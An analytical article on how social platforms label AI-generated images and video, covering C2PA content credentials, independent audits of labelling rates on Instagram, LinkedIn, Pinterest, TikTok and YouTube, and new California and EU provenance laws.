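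YouTube made its labels for photorealistic AI content much easier to see in 2026. According to its post *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the label now appears directly below the player on long videos and on the picture itself on Shorts. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content, viewers still have to expand the description. Since May, YouTube has also added labels automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. Creators can usually remove a label they think is wrong, but not when C2PA metadata shows that AI generated the whole video. Even then, viewers see only the label, not the credential. The post doesn't mention the 2024 idea of marking camera footage.

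Meta uses an "AI info" label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. On Instagram, it appears beside AI content in the Feed, Reels and Explore tabs, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Creators can apply it themselves, and Instagram told Net Influencer that it adds the label whenever it detects AI tools. TikTok labels content as AI-generated and lets users choose how much of it they see in their feeds.

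Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that users saw over 360 million labelled items on Facebook between 1 and 29 October 2024, and over 330 million on Instagram. C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items by July 2026. Neither company gave the number of AI posts it had missed, so these totals don't show what share of AI posts were labelled. The totals also include labels based on sources other than credentials, such as creators' own declarations.

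Meta's figures suggest that people rarely look any further. In those 29 days, it recorded over 1 trillion views of the label on Instagram and over 60 million actions, such as clicking to learn more, or roughly one action for every 17,000 views. Facebook's rate was about one in 15,000. Meta counts a view whenever the label loads, so many of those viewers may never have noticed it.

### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

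Meta introduced its first label, "Made with AI", in May 2024. Photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, and Meta changed it to "AI info". In September 2024, Meta announced another change so that labels would "better reflect the extent of AI used", according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). PetaPixel said this penalized people less for adjusting a real photo with an AI feature in Lightroom or Photoshop.

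The photographers found a problem with how platforms display credentials, and better credentials won't fix it. A credential can record that someone used AI to remove a lamp post, but a two-word label can't show whether AI was used for that edit or to invent the whole scene.

The problem returned in November 2026, when The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), the paper's email warned that the program's features use AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and can mark photographs as AI-generated. Adobe says that its apps automatically add C2PA labels when people use certain generative tools, that the law requires these labels, and that users can't turn them off. The Times was a founding partner of the CAI, so its decision to avoid an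 Adobe product because of such labels is awkward for Parsons. The decision is also sensible, because a false AI label could badly damage a news photograph's credibility.

### Three tests

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that it had a credential containing the words "Created using Generative AI". They then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential, and only YouTube showed viewers any disclosure. Its notice read "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI, and was in the description, which viewers had to click to open.

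A test of one clip can't establish a labelling rate, and some of the platforms tested had never promised to label video. Meta and Pinterest had promised to use credentials to label only AI images, and Snapchat had no apparent ties to the standard. But TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use credentials to label AI video, and neither labelled the clip.

Indicator ran a much larger test the same month, publishing 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own in-app tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which is hard to excuse because each company controlled both the generator and the platform.

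In March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five sites. This appears to be the latest independent test of several platforms. The table combines its results with details IPTC published about which generators each platform recognized.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognized |
|---|---|---|
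| LinkedIn | 67% | All OpenAI and Google content, but not Meta AI's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI and Meta AI content, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About half | All OpenAI content, but not Meta AI's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta AI's content |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some Meta AI images |

Whether the same file got a label also depended on the device used to upload it.

These percentages cover AI labels of any kind. A platform may have applied one because it read a credential, read other metadata or recognized the content with its own software. Some of the files, notably those from Meta AI, had no credential. The two audits also used different samples, which may explain some of the change between them. Indicator posted only AI content, so its audits don't measure how often platforms put AI labels on real photographs, which was the photographers' complaint.

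### Parsons' reply and his forecast

Google and LinkedIn didn't respond to Indicator about the first audit, and Meta, Pinterest and TikTok would not comment on the record. Parsons did comment, telling Indicator that "display on platforms is inconsistent". He added that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. He also said, "We expect adoption of display to increase in the coming months."

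Five months later, Indicator's second audit gave him some support. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of AI content than in the first audit, and LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. That is a clear change for LinkedIn and Pinterest, which had not labelled the Post's Sora video in October. Since OpenAI attaches credentials to its output, the result also suggests that all three platforms now act on them.

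Parsons's forecast was right if "display" means showing an AI label, though it was modest, with no figure or deadline. There is less evidence that platforms increasingly show the credential itself, and he had already admitted to The Verge that progress on this was slow.

His remark about internal use is harder to check, because outsiders can't tell a platform that reads a credential without acting on it from one that never reads it. Instagram's failure to label most AI images fits either explanation.

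YouTube redesigned its labels after the March audit, and Meta tightened its rules only in December, so the figures above may understate what both platforms now do. None of the three tests covered Google Search or Google's ads.

### Why platforms miss so much

Mismatched metadata explains much of the March result. If Indicator used roughly equal numbers of files from its three generators, a platform that recognized every file from two of them and none from the third would score 67%. LinkedIn and Pinterest both fit that pattern, though each missed a different generator.

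IPTC explains that Meta AI marks its images with Digital Source Type, a field in IPTC's long-established photo metadata. OpenAI and Google use the same vocabulary but put it inside a C2PA credential. LinkedIn reads only the credential, while Instagram seems to read only the photo field. If that is right, Instagram was making little use of the credentials that Adobe had praised Meta for supporting. Pinterest reads both, but it could interpret only OpenAI's credentials, because Google's use a different version of the specification and contain more complex statements.

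IPTC recommends that AI companies mark their files in both ways. It has an interest in this, since one of the formats is its own, but the advice would have helped in several of these cases. The Pinterest failure is the most uncomfortable for C2PA, because a willing platform couldn't read a credential from a member of C2PA's own steering committee. At the start of 2026, the Content Authenticity Initiative wrote that interoperability was "emerging as a practical reality". Two months later, that was true for only some pairs of companies.

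The removal of credentials on upload probably explains fewer of the missing labels, because a platform can read the credential and add a label before discarding the credential, much as LinkedIn does with its pin. The removal matters more when someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, because the second platform receives a file with no credential to read.

Parsons' remedy for removed metadata is Durable Content Credentials, which add a watermark and a fingerprint as backups. He told PetaPixel that fingerprinting is "immune to information removal because there is no information to remove". That describes the method fairly, but the platform receiving the file must still compute the fingerprint and search a database for a match. A platform that doesn't yet read the metadata in a file seems unlikely to do this extra work.

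Cloudflare launched an option for preserving credentials in February 2025, but it works only when the site owner or creator "opts to preserve them", according to the Content Authenticity Initiative. Cloudflare serves a fifth of the web, so the option could cover at most that share, and the initiative didn't say how many sites had turned it on. The option also doesn't change what Instagram or TikTok does to an upload.

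Many critics blame a lack of will. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at UC Berkeley, had said after the first audit that disclosure did not seem to be the platforms' highest priority. Platforms have commercial reasons to hesitate. Hutchinson notes that users may be less likely to share a post with an AI label, and that mistaken labels annoy creators. The companies told Indicator, on background, that labelling was a work in progress and would improve, and it did improve on four of the five platforms.

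In February 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, ruled on a clip of President Biden that someone had looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. The Board agreed that the clip didn't break Meta's policy on manipulated media, because nobody had used AI to alter it. But it recommended that Meta label misleading media instead of removing it, and apply the label to every identical copy across its platforms. Meta says this recommendation helped lead to its AI labels. Two years later, Instagram labelled only some Meta AI images, far short of the consistency the Board had asked for.

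On 2 December 2026, Meta shifted more of the work of labelling AI content to creators. Instagram will stop recommending realistic AI images and videos that their creators haven't labelled (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Facebook adopted a similar rule and will restrict the whole profile or Page of people who repeatedly break it (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Creators can ask Meta to review decisions they think are mistaken. The threat of lost reach may well produce more labels, including on files that never had a credential. But Meta still has to detect the posts that people don't declare, which was Instagram's weak point in March.

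### The new laws

From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to show provenance data. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies this duty to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. The state revised the details on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the new text.

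The law will require platforms to detect provenance data and show clearly whether it identifies content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a device such as a camera. They must name the AI system or device where that applies, and let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a download. They also may not knowingly strip the data, "to the extent technically feasible". These requirements go well beyond an "AI info" label.

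The law doesn't require platforms to find AI content that has no provenance data, so images from generators that don't mark their output can remain unlabelled. Platforms may also ignore data that doesn't fit a widely adopted standard. SB 1000, also signed on 30 September, now requires AI companies to use marks that work with recognized industry standards, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. The bill's author warned that AI companies could otherwise comply with methods that platforms never read, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The bill also dropped the requirement that AI companies offer users a visible label, which makes the platforms' role more important.

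The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A single breach that lasted all year would cost about $1.8 million. That is a trivial sum for Google or Meta, though a court might find many breaches at once.

On 2 August 2026, a California law began requiring AI companies to offer a free tool for checking whether their systems had made a piece of content. Ten days later, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them, although the law may not have covered all thirteen companies. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must embed provenance data by default, where technically feasible.

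The EU's rules on marking and detecting AI content also took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office. Maxwell (2026) reports in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that Becker, who co-wrote the original California law, says the state's legislators worked closely with the EU so that the two sets of rules would start together.

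In the Content Authenticity Initiative's yearly review, Parsons wrote that regulation had "undeniably accelerated awareness and adoption in 2025" but "did not create this mission". The mission did come first, since the CAI began in 2019 and California passed its law in 2024. He is probably also right that regulation sped up adoption, at least for attaching credentials, because Adobe now cites the law as the reason its users can't turn some labels off. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, was harsher, telling Indicator after the March audit that it showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is unfair to LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, which improved before any California duty applied to them, but it is hard to dispute for Instagram.
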